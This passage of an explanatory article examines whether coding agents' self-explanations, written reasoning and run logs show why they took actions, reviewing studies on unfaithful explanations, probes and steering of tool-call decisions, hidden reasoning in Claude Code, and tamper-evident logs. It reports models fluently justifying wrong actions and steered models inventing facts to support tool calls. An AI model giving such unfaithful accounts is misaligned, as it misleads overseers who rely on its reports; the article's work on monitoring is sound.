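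Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but the model failed their check against hand coding, and they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Of the 99 claims they coded by hand, the model accepted 37 that they had rejected and rejected only seven that they had accepted.

### Reasons the agent gives

When there is no log entry to check a stated reason against, the reason has to be tested through behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) does this with two decisions much simpler than choosing a file: whether a film review is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another. In the review task, a model labels a review and then tries to make the smallest edit that would change its own label, for instance replacing "dull" with "gripping". It then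 labels the edited review. If the label changes, the edit counts as a faithful explanation, because the model correctly predicted what would change its decision.

They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own label in 4% of cases and the largest in 89%. For Qwen, the figures were 12% and 87%. Across both tasks, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. This is good news for self-explanations, since the models behind current coding agents are much stronger than the smallest ones tested.

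Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking a model for the edit. The plain prompt only requested the edit. The second version made the request in the conversation where the model had given its label. The third had the model list the words responsible for its label and then change only those. This third version produced the most convincing edits. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, its edits overlapped most with the words that human annotators had marked as relevant.

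But those edits changed the model's label less often than edits made in the same conversation in 13 of the 20 combinations, and Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for a rationale lowers faithfulness. The comparison with the plain prompt is mixed. The rationale version did better in 11 of the 20 combinations, but it did worst of the three versions for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. An explanation can therefore look more like a human's reasons without being a better guide to what the model will do.

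A successful edit doesn't show that the edited word decided the original label. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a film review would change the label that almost any competent classifier gives, so the edit shows only that the model can identify the kind of word that matters in such a review. Choosing a file also depends on a far longer context than labelling a review does, and the harness usually samples the choice, whereas these models gave the same label every time.

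*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports a small test in which one system made the choices and another explained them. A conventional program adjusted electricity generation using data on German demand, and a language model wrote one sentence about each action. The researchers selected actions that went in the wrong direction, such as cutting generation just before demand rose, when the program's planner had ranked an opposite action higher. They then asked three models from different companies why the program had acted as it did, giving each model 20 cases.

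GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. They cited the correct figures but presented the action as, for example, a way to keep costs down or smooth out demand. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to rank the models (58% to 92% for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and 76% to 99% for Gemini). The prompt also described the action as deliberate and asked for the reason, which invites a justification. Raval and colleagues didn't try a neutral question, and their records don't show how they selected the 20 cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may be more critical.

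An explanation that justifies a wrong action can still be true, since a program can make a bad choice for exactly the reason the explainer gives. The more important point for coding agents is that these models produced fluent reasons from a few numbers, with no access to the program's planning. A coding agent's explanation of its own choice may draw on more than that, but its fluency isn't evidence that it does.

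### When an explanation counts as evidence

Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because it takes only one question and the answer is often right. If an agent says it opened `totals.py` because of its name, it has a fair chance of being correct even without access to its earlier state, because file names are informative about where to look. Explanations also help a developer decide what to test. The context may contain tens of thousands of tokens, any of which could have influenced the choice, and that is too many to remove one at a time. If the agent mentions a line in `AGENTS.md`, the developer can start by removing that line, which wastes at most one test.

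An explanation must be specific to be worth testing, and it must refer only to things the agent had seen when it made the choice. "It seemed the most relevant place to start" fits any file and any outcome. "It came first in the search results" implies that the agent would open the file less often if it came last. If the developer moves the file to the end of the results and the agent does open it less often, that result is evidence that position matters, whereas the explanation only suggested what to test.

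An agent's explanation can count as evidence without its own test only if the agent has accurately explained similar choices whose causes are known. Researchers could create such choices by adding a reminder that names `rounding.py` to the context. Suppose this raises the share of runs in which the agent opens that file first from 30% to 90%. Then at least 60 of every 90 such openings with the reminder present depended on it. If the agent is asked to explain each of these openings and mentions the reminder in only 10 of every 90, its explanations usually leave out the main cause.

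The developer could also give the same transcripts to a different model and ask it why the agent opened the file. If that model cites the reminder just as often, the agent's answers may still be accurate, but they are not evidence that the agent has information about its choice beyond what another model can infer from the transcript.

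## Whether the reasoning written before a tool call shows its cause

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the billing example, the model might write that a one-cent error probably arises where the invoice lines are added up, which looks like `totals.py`, and then write the call that opens that file. This reasoning can influence the call, unlike an explanation given afterwards, because the model computes the call's probabilities from the context plus everything it has just written.

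The sum that gives the probability of opening a file can therefore be grouped by the reasoning r that the model writes first:

P(file | context) = Σ P(r | context) × P(file | context, r)

Suppose the agent runs 100 times from the same context and opens `totals.py` in 55 of the runs (these numbers are invented). In 60 runs, its reasoning is about adding up lines, and it opens the file in 54 of them. In the other 40, its reasoning is about rounding or tests, and it opens the file only once. Because every run started from the same context, this difference must come from what the model wrote along the way. If the agent instead opened the file about 55% of the time whatever it had written, the reasoning would have no influence.

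Even if the written reasoning strongly influences the tool call, the reason it gives isn't necessarily correct. The reasoning may affect the call only because it contains the name `totals.py`, which makes the same name more likely in the call, whatever argument surrounds it.

A bug in Claude Code hints at what happens when an agent loses its earlier reasoning. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the harness keep deleting it on every turn after that. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) lists this as one of three causes of a drop in quality. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of Claude as seeming "forgetful and repetitive", and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that users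 noticed strange tool choices. But these were users' impressions, and Claude Code also ran with a lower default reasoning effort for most of that time, so the missing reasoning may not fully explain them.

### A decision readable before the first word

If the context already determines the choice, the reasoning has little effect on it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs of this in two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave each model tool definitions and requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and recorded whether it called a tool. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The requests from BFCL include simple ones that a tool can handle and others that none of the offered tools fits.

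A model processes each token in a series of layers, and the researchers recorded the activations at several layers and positions. The most interesting position is the last one before the model writes its first token of reasoning. For each layer and position they trained a separate probe:

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts the weights so that p is close to 1 when the model goes on to call a tool and close to 0 otherwise. The probe predicts a call when p is at least 0.5.

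Esakkiraja and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a call gets a higher p than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Before any reasoning, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four settings. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or one of the two predictions was wrong.

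A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model had already decided. The activations at the end of the prompt also carry information about the request and the tools, and whether a competent model calls a tool depends largely on whether one fits the request. The probe might be detecting that fit, in which case it would predict the decision the same way a person who had seen the request would.

### Pushing the decision the other way

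Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations they had found affect behaviour. They used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations at the position just before the reasoning, with μ₊ taken over cases in which the model called a tool and μ₋ over cases in which it didn't. In a new run, h is the original activations and α is the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards a call, and a negative α pushes it away from one.

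For each model and benchmark, they took 100 cases in which the model normally called a tool and pushed it away from calling, and 100 in which it normally didn't and pushed it towards a call. With the strongest push and reasoning switched on, the decision flipped in these shares of cases:

| Model and benchmark | From call to no call | From no call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
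| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they added a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true statements from false ones. It flipped no decisions, so the flips don't come from adding just any vector of that size.

In one case, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool, `set_volume`, controls playback volume. The probe's estimated probability of a call was 0.16. Without the added vector, the model reasoned that it could not play audio, told the user so and made no call. With the vector added, it again noted that the request was about playing music, not volume. It then suggested that the user might want the song played through the available function, concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and made that call. Someone who read only this reasoning would see a bad argument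 but could not tell that a vector had been added.

Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the normal ones and sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 of the flips towards a call. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented facts, parameter values or user wishes, and in 48 it had acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds, as in the `set_volume` case. They also agreed on 88 flips away from a call, of which only four involved invented support and 61 involved long hesitation or wavering between the two actions. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally called the search tool after five sentences. Under steering, it wrote almost three times as much, including doubts about whether the city needed a state, and finally asked the user for more details.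 The reasoning therefore often justified a flipped decision, but mainly when the steering was towards a call. The judging models were also given the direction of the steering, which may have biased their verdicts.

The steering experiment doesn't establish that the model decides before it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so it was still acting when the model wrote its reasoning and the tool call. Testing the early state alone would mean adding the vector only at the position it was computed from.

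The results without reasoning suggest that the reasoning had some influence on the calls. On When2Call, the strongest push induced calls in only 29% of cases when Qwen3-4B responded directly, compared with 62% when it reasoned first. The vector may work partly by changing the text in a way that makes the call more likely, although a longer response also gives the vector more steps to act on. In the `set_volume` case, the sentence about setting the volume to 100 may well have contributed to the call, even though the vector caused both.

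### Decisions that take shape during the reasoning

A related model gave a very different result on a harder judgement. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for instance to correct a factual error, or to stay silent. Mendi and Bent compared probes trained before and after the reasoning with a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. The probe's AUROC was 0.664 before the reasoning, hardly better than the text classifier's 0.631, and rose to 0.976 afterwards.

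Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning, and the probe reached 0.997 at the end of that version's prompt. A probe can therefore find a decision at that position, so the low figure must have another cause. *Therefore I am. I Think* reports figures above 0.90, but its main results include no text-only comparison, so it is unclear how much of the early signal goes beyond what could be predicted from the request alone.

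Mendi and Bent then changed the reasoning itself. Without any reasoning, the model spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. Cutting the reasoning short also changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format. Compared with filler, the real first half of the reasoning brought decisions closer to those made after full reasoning. This effect of the content was modest but statistically reliable. A developer who deletes an agent's reasoning and sees it open a different file would need a similar filler control before concluding that the deleted argument mattered.

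Training a model to depend more on its reasoning may not be easy. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalising a model during training when a probe can already predict its decision before the reasoning, but they haven't tried it. Mendi and Bent tried a behavioural version, which gave the model an extra reward when completing the reasoning led to a different decision than cutting it short. The reward did not measurably increase the model's dependence on its reasoning. They suspect a model can earn the reward by relying on the presence of a reasoning passage rather than its contents.

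*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines two errors in deciding whether to call a tool. Over-calling means calling a tool when none of those offered applies, and a missed call means not using a tool that the task requires. The probes needed only one or two individual neurons (single units within a layer) to detect missed calls, and between two and 16 to detect over-calling. With reasoning switched off, probes at the end of the prompt detected both errors with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 1.00 across six models.

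With reasoning switched on, Ke and colleagues compared the end of the prompt with the end of the reasoning in four Qwen3 models. Because errors can be rare, they also report average precision, which is high when most of the cases that the probe ranks at the top are real errors. For over-calling, the results were:

| Model | AUROC, end of prompt | AUROC, end of reasoning | Average precision, end of prompt | Average precision, end of reasoning |
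|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.975 | 1.00 | 0.907 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.609 | 0.789 | 0.083 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.927 | 0.743 | 0.415 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 1.00 |

Ke and colleagues conclude that the decision to over-call forms during the reasoning. The 4B model fits this conclusion best. But in the 1.7B and 14B models the probe was already accurate at the end of the prompt, and in the 8B model the AUROC fell. In all four models, the probe could predict missed calls before the reasoning, with an AUROC of at least 0.946. The over-calling figures are probably also based on few errors, since with one standard prompt the 4B model over-called at a rate of 0.7% with reasoning and 29.7% without it. That drop is evidence that reasoning changes what the model does, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the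 change in format.

Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only those on which the model made the error every time or never. This would have excluded the choice between `totals.py` and `rounding.py`, which varies between runs. A probe at the end of the prompt can't predict which file the agent will open in a particular run, because the activations there are the same in every rerun and the model hasn't yet sampled the text that separates the runs. At best, the probe can estimate that the agent will open `totals.py` in 55% of them.

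This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. When the prompt makes the right action obvious, most reruns end the same way and a probe can predict the outcome early. The outcome may depend on what the model writes if it has to weigh several considerations, as in the group conversations. This is still a guess, because none of the studies varied how obvious the choice was while keeping the model and the task the same.

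### A word about to be written

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon objected to many such probes. A model often names several candidates in its reasoning before choosing one. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, so a probe at that point may detect the upcoming word rather than a decision.

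To separate the two, Han and colleagues used artificial logic puzzles with several possible answers. They trained probes at the position just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in runs where it hadn't yet named the right one. One probe predicted the next name, and another of the same kind predicted the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next name was identified in 96.6% of cases (23.4% expected by chance), but the final answer in only 22.1% (18.6% by chance). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Accuracy for the final answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before.

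Their follow-up shows that this doesn't happen everywhere. On multiple-choice exam questions with Qwen3-8B, a probe that reads all the preceding reasoning predicted the final answer with accuracy 62.8 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 23.0 points for the next option to be mentioned. The probe could predict the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. Since the model, task, positions and probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, Han and colleagues can't say which of them reversed the result.

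The objection applies most directly to probes at or near the end of the reasoning, when the model has often written what it will do or is about to. It affects the 0.976 in *Why2Speak*, the right-hand figures in the over-calling table, and the near-perfect final readings of Esakkiraja and colleagues. Mendi and Bent give the same warning about their own late probes. The rise in probe accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the decision forms during the reasoning. The filler experiment is better evidence for this because it measures decisions rather than activations.

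The objection that a probe may only be detecting the next word mostly doesn't apply when the probe is read before any reasoning. The next word then starts the reasoning and usually gives no sign of the decision. In the `set_volume` case, the normal and the steered reasoning both began by repeating the user's request. The next word therefore can't explain an AUROC above 0.90 at that position, though the probe may still be detecting features of the request rather than a decision. With reasoning switched off, the model's next words begin either the tool call or a direct answer. Predicting the next word is then practically the same as predicting the decision, and the probe can't show what role reasoning plays.

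### From calling a tool to choosing a file

None of these experiments used a coding agent in a repository. The researchers probed open models, with at most 20 billion parameters, because they needed access to the activations. The commercial models behind Claude Code and Codex may rely on their reasoning more or less than the open models do.

The decisions in these studies also differ from the choice of which file to read. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Ke and colleagues studied whether a model calls a tool at all, and Mendi and Bent studied whether it speaks. A coding agent in the middle of a task calls some tool at almost every step, so a probe for "call or no call" would predict "call" nearly every time and wouldn't help predict whether the agent opens `totals.py`. Other researchers have found vectors for particular tools, but the file is an argument inside the call, and the agent may open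 `totals.py` and `rounding.py` with the same tool.

The objection from Han and colleagues would be especially relevant to file choices. An agent often writes something like "I'll start with `totals.py`" just before it opens the file. A probe placed just before the last word of that sentence would predict the file accurately, but it might detect only the name the agent is about to write. To test whether the search results had already settled the choice, a researcher would have to probe the activations after the results and before the first word of reasoning, then compare the probe with a classifier given only the text of the results.

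### What developers can see

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can read all of its reasoning, but Claude Code users normally can't read all of Claude's. According to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*, version 2.1.69, from early March 2026, hid the reasoning by default, although the model still produced it. In April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the setting affects only whether the reasoning is displayed, and that most people don't look at it. He added that the `showThinkingSummaries` option brings back summaries. A user replied that he wanted the actual text, because he stops Claude when he sees it reasoning in the wrong direction.

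Cherny was answering a complaint from Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, whose team had analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, she found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, and linked this decline to the hidden reasoning. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort at about the same time, which could explain the shift even if hiding the reasoning had no effect. But users couldn't easily check whether the hidden reasoning had become shorter, and Laurenzo asked Anthropic to show at least the number of reasoning tokens for each request.

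The local logs don't supply the missing reasoning. McCanna (June 2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, reported searching the session logs on his own machine for the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. By his reading of Anthropic's documentation, the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, only Anthropic has the key, and the service returns a summary. Access to the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

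The change had reached the general press a few weeks earlier in Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column of 27 May, *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*. As Futurism's *Black Box AI* retells it, developers at Claude Code workshops in London worried about how much autonomy such agents now have, and some pointed out that recent versions no longer displayed the chain of thought. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was poor communication, not a lack of controls.

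A summary of the model's reasoning is much weaker evidence of why the agent opened `totals.py` than the original text. The summary is a separate text made from the full reasoning that preceded the call, and it may leave out the sentence that mattered, such as a passing mention of `rounding.py`. A developer also can't edit encrypted reasoning and rerun the step to see whether the call changes. Full access would not remove every problem, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable. Developers without the full text can still see which calls the agent made and in what order, if the harness recorded them.

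## What a log of the run records and what it leaves out

The log line from the billing example, "step 4, read file, `billing/totals.py`, success", confirms that the agent opened the file. It doesn't show which version the agent read, what else the model had in its context, or which model made the call. The harness writes the log, so the harness's developers decide how many of these details a reviewer can find later.

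### A record for step 4

Jarmak lists what a fuller record should contain. The run as a whole needs the task, the model and configuration versions, and the starting state of the repository. Each step needs the actor, its inputs, the action, the tool's request and response, and the resulting state. For step 4, with invented details, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for step 4 | What stays open without it |
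|---|---|---|
| Task and starting state | "invoice totals are one cent off", commit `3f9c2e1` | Which version of the code the agent was working on |
| Actor | Main agent, not a subagent | Whether the agent that later edited the file had seen its text |
| Model, harness and settings | Exact versions, reasoning effort, sampling settings | Whether an update or a changed setting explains a change in behaviour |
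| Inputs | Copy of the full request, including the search results from step 3 | What the model had in front of it when it chose |
| Chosen action | Read a file | Whether the step was a read, a search or an edit |
| Tool request | `billing/totals.py`, lines 1–120 | Which part of the file the agent asked for |
| Tool response | 120 lines of text, no error | Whether the text reached the model |
| Resulting state | No files changed | Whether the step altered anything that later steps depended on |
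| Alternatives | None saved | How close the agent came to opening another file |

The inputs matter most for finding out what caused a decision, because a developer can't rerun the decision without them. Jarmak warns that a pointer to the "current repository state" is not enough, since the code will have changed by the time anyone reviews the run. If the input text is too large or sensitive for the log, the record can hold a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text), and the harness can keep the text elsewhere under tighter access.

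The log should record the model version at every step because it can change during a session. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026) describes cases in which the harness retries a flagged request on another model. Settings can matter as much as the model version. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares runs of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at different levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and the highest level, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs in which the agent looked over its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. A reviewer who doesn't know the effort level could easily mistake this for a difference between models.

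Jarmak also wants the record to separate observations from interpretations. The three paths that the search printed are an observation, while a statement by the model that the error must be in `totals.py` would be an interpretation. If a log stores both as "messages", a later reader may mistake the model's guess for something found in the repository.

There is little evidence of how much such records help, though the argument for them is sensible. Jarmak cites no controlled comparison with plain transcripts, only two practitioners' accounts of their own systems. Having everything in one place also doesn't make the decisive step easy to find. Jarmak reports that Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 148 expert-annotated traces, and the best model located the problems correctly in only 11% of them, though newer models may do better.

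### Reads that the log doesn't call reads

Searching the log for "read file" finds only the files the agent opened with a dedicated reading tool. An agent with a command line can also print a file with `cat`, or part of one with `sed -n '1,120p'`, and the harness logs these reads as shell commands.

Badertdinov and Golubev had to deal with this when they compared 143,209 trajectories from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. They wrote a program that sorts every tool call into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading or editing, by matching patterns in the command. It shows how much a count of dedicated read calls can miss:

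| Model and harness | Share of recognised reads made with a dedicated tool |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 90.5% |
| Opus 4.7 in a generic harness | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in a generic harness | 0.0% |

Anyone who counted only dedicated read calls would conclude that GPT-5.5 never opened a file. The high share in Claude Code is probably due in part to its instructions, which, according to the changelog, Anthropic changed in early 2026 to steer the model towards the reading tool and away from `cat` and `sed`. In the generic harness, the share of reads that used `sed -n` rose from 6.9% with Opus 4.6 to 57.7% with Opus 5, so simple logs miss more reads with newer models.

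Pattern matching also makes mistakes. Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 calls and used a label as the reference when at least five models agreed on it. Their pattern-matching program matched the reference 82.4% of the time on the main category, but only 77.0% of the time on whether the target was a test file. No human checked the labels, and the check didn't measure how many actions the program missed altogether.

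Even so, tool calls alone contain a lot of information about how an agent works. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and whose shares of solved tasks were within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent on exploration and the number of test runs. In 58 pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three of the six. When the researchers split a single agent's runs in half and compared the halves, they found differences like these in only 0.78% of the splits.

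Badertdinov and Golubev also used eight such features to build two profiles of each of 111 agents, one from each half of the repositories, and tried to match them. The closest profile belonged to the right agent in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% by chance, although some agents may have been easier to recognise because they had worked on different tasks. A reviewer with many logs and no model names could therefore often work out which agent produced them. But a profile averages an agent's habits over many runs and can't explain why the agent opened `totals.py` at step 4. Badertdinov and Golubev left out the models' reasoning and make no claim about intent.

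Some shell commands don't name the files they read. If the agent runs `cat billing/*.py`, the log contains the pattern, and a reviewer needs the repository as it was at that moment to work out which files matched. A search prints matching lines from many files, so the agent may have seen three lines of `rounding.py` without reading the rest of it.

Monitoring the operating system would catch every file that a program opens, including files whose contents never reach the model. When the agent runs the tests, for example, Python loads `rounding.py`, but the model may receive only "1 failed". To find out whether the model could have read the file, a reviewer has to check the text that the harness returned to the model.

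Even with the dedicated file-reading tool, a read call may not return the file's text. Until 3 November 2026, if Claude Code's agent reread an unchanged file, the tool could return a note that nothing had changed since the last read instead of the text. A list of calls would then show two reads of `totals.py`, although the model had received the file's contents only once.

### Files and options without an entry

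A file that the agent never opened has no read entry, but the log may still show whether the agent came across its path. In the billing example, the response to the search in step 3 contains the path `billing/rounding.py`, so the agent had the chance to open it. If no tool response contains that path, the agent may have had no evidence that the file existed. A reader can't tell these cases apart if the log keeps the calls but omits the responses.

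The agent may also have tried to open the file and failed. If a permission rule blocks the call and the harness logs only successful calls, the log will not show the attempt. Claude Code's debug logs did not include failed and denied calls until 30 January 2026.

Jarmak asks for rejected alternatives only where the system represented them, as Copilot does when it scores its tools. The software never stored the 0.30 for `rounding.py`, and it normally discards even the probabilities of individual tokens after sampling one.

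Saving the token probabilities would help less than it seems, because they can make an open choice look certain. Suppose the model has just written "I'll start with `totals.py`" and then begins the call. By then the probability of the token `totals` is close to 1, and the log might show 0.99. The chance of 0.55 applied before the model wrote that sentence and covers all the texts it could have written instead.

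### Text the model no longer had

A transcript lists everything that happened in a session, but after compaction the model no longer receives all of it. If the agent read `rounding.py` at step 2 and the harness summarised the conversation at step 30, the transcript still contains the file's text, but the model may have received only one sentence about it at step 31. A reviewer who reads the transcript from the top will think the agent ignored text that was still in its context.

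The transcript may not show which version of the conversation the model received. Establishing that requires a copy of the request, or at least its hash. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added idle compaction to Claude Code's VS Code extension and desktop app. When a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens sits idle, the harness prepares a summary. It uses the summary for the next message only if the prompt cache, a temporary store that saves the service from processing the same text again, has expired. The model can therefore receive the same conversation in full or as a summary, depending on how long it sat idle.

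Keeping every request in full takes a lot of space because each one repeats most of the one before. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the last request contains 100,000 tokens, but all 50 together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. The harness can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and recording each request as a list of its pieces' hashes.

### Code inspected and code needed

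Even a complete list of what the agent read doesn't show whether it read the right things. Checking that requires a reference, which *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) provides for 1,136 issues from 66 repositories. Experienced developers traced the dependencies of each known fix and marked the code someone would need to write that fix, which took about 40 minutes per issue. To check that the marked code was sufficient, they gave GPT-5 only that code and five attempts to write a patch that passed the tests. If all five failed, other annotators repeated the work before the group agreed on a final version.

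The benchmark reconstructs an agent's reading by extracting file paths and line ranges from its trajectory. It then calculates two figures:

recall = (needed code that the agent inspected) / (all needed code)

precision = (needed code that the agent inspected) / (all code the agent inspected)

If the billing fix requires `totals.py` and `rounding.py`, and the agent reads `totals.py` and the test file, both figures are 50% at the level of files. On a subset of 500 issues, four models from 2025 achieved these results with the command-line harness Mini-SWE-Agent:

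| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% |

On average, the agents missed between 28% and 41% of the files they needed. Most of the lines that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected were not ones the annotators had marked.

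The number of read entries in a log is a poor guide to how much an agent has read. Devstral 2 retrieved code in about 22 steps per issue, but it read only 12 lines at a time, for a total of about 265. GPT-5 used about six steps and read 119 lines at a time, for a total of roughly 700.

Low precision isn't necessarily a fault, because the annotators knew the fix when they marked the code, whereas an agent often has to open a file to find out that it doesn't matter. *CONTEXTBENCH* cautions against treating precision as a strict penalty for every extra line. More elaborate harnesses with GPT-5 had lower precision than Mini-SWE-Agent, which the paper describes as a sign of over-engineering. But Prometheus, the harness with the lowest precision for files, solved the most issues, 51.2% compared with 47.2%.

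The record also relies partly on the agents' own statements. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it had used to write the patch. In the OpenHands harness, the agent also had to announce the file and lines before each command that would print code. If the agent left out an announcement, a reconstruction based on the announcements would miss that read.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that agents find relevant code and then fail to use it. The measured drop between retrieved and used code ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 to 0.44 for Devstral 2. If use is measured by the agent's final list, some of the drop may come from incomplete lists. An agent that reads `test_billing.py` and rules it out has used the file, but would have no reason to list it. Tool responses are better evidence of what the agent read than a list is, but they can't establish what it used.

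### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, many Claude Code users could no longer see which files the agent was reading. According to WXLCKNO's *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash*, version 2.1.20 replaced file names and search patterns with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Users opened several GitHub issues asking for the paths back, or at least for a setting to show them. Anthropic mentioned such collapsed groups in its changelog on 27 January, but the press did not cover the dispute until mid-February.

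Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* summarises The Register's report of 16 February. Developers wanted to see the file names so they could check security, go back over a conversation, and stop the agent before it wasted tokens. One said that "knowing what context Claude is pulling helps me catch mistakes early". beardyw (2026) posted the same report to a discussion site, where another developer said he wanted to catch problems such as the agent reading the entire codebase because it had misunderstood the request.

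Briefly also quotes an unnamed speaker, apparently from Anthropic, who defended the change as "a way to simplify the UI so you can focus on what matters", meaning the edits and the output of commands and external tools. The day after The Register's report, Anthropic changed the display again. According to the changelog, Claude Code now showed the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent worked on it.

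That restored part of what the developers had asked for. Someone watching the screen could again see the agent open the wrong file. But the entry applies only to groups still in progress, so a developer scrolling back later would still find "Read 3 files".

In *Claude Code hid file-access data*, Sawers (2026) wrote that Claude Code was showing less detail about file access, and announced in his headline a new open-source tool for observing the agent. The title is a little misleading, because Claude Code still had the file names and had only stopped displaying them by default. The summary line included an instruction to press ctrl+o to expand it.

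A change to the display makes little difference to someone checking what the agent did last Tuesday, as long as the stored record stays complete. But the developers mostly wanted to intervene during the run, and a file on disk doesn't help much with that. A reviewer is worse off if the harness shows file names on screen but doesn't save them, because the display is no use after the run.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

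A reviewer may also doubt whether the log is genuine, especially if it comes from the company that sells the agent. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that makes later changes detectable. It writes one line for each tool call, model call or approval, and each line includes a hash of the line before it. In simplified form:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

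H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous line. If someone changes `totals.py` to `rounding.py` in step 4, the hash of that line changes and no longer matches the one stored in step 5. Anyone with the file can run this check without a key or the vendor's permission.

Whoever controls the whole file can still delete step 4 and recompute all later hashes, which leaves a consistent chain with one step fewer. To guard against this, an outside party, called a witness, regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has noted 12 records and the vendor later presents 11, at least one record is missing.

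A witness can detect a deletion only if it stored its count before someone removed the entry. It also can't detect an action that the package never logged. If the agent reads `rounding.py` through a shell command that the recorder doesn't capture, the chain and the witness's count will still match. The hash chain proves that the existing entries are unaltered, but whether the log is complete depends on where the recorder is placed in the harness.

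Halo-record also stores a hash and a redacted summary instead of raw arguments. This protects secrets, but a developer can't reconstruct the context from a hash, so the package doesn't produce a full decision record by itself. If the harness keeps the requests elsewhere, a developer could use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered those requests.

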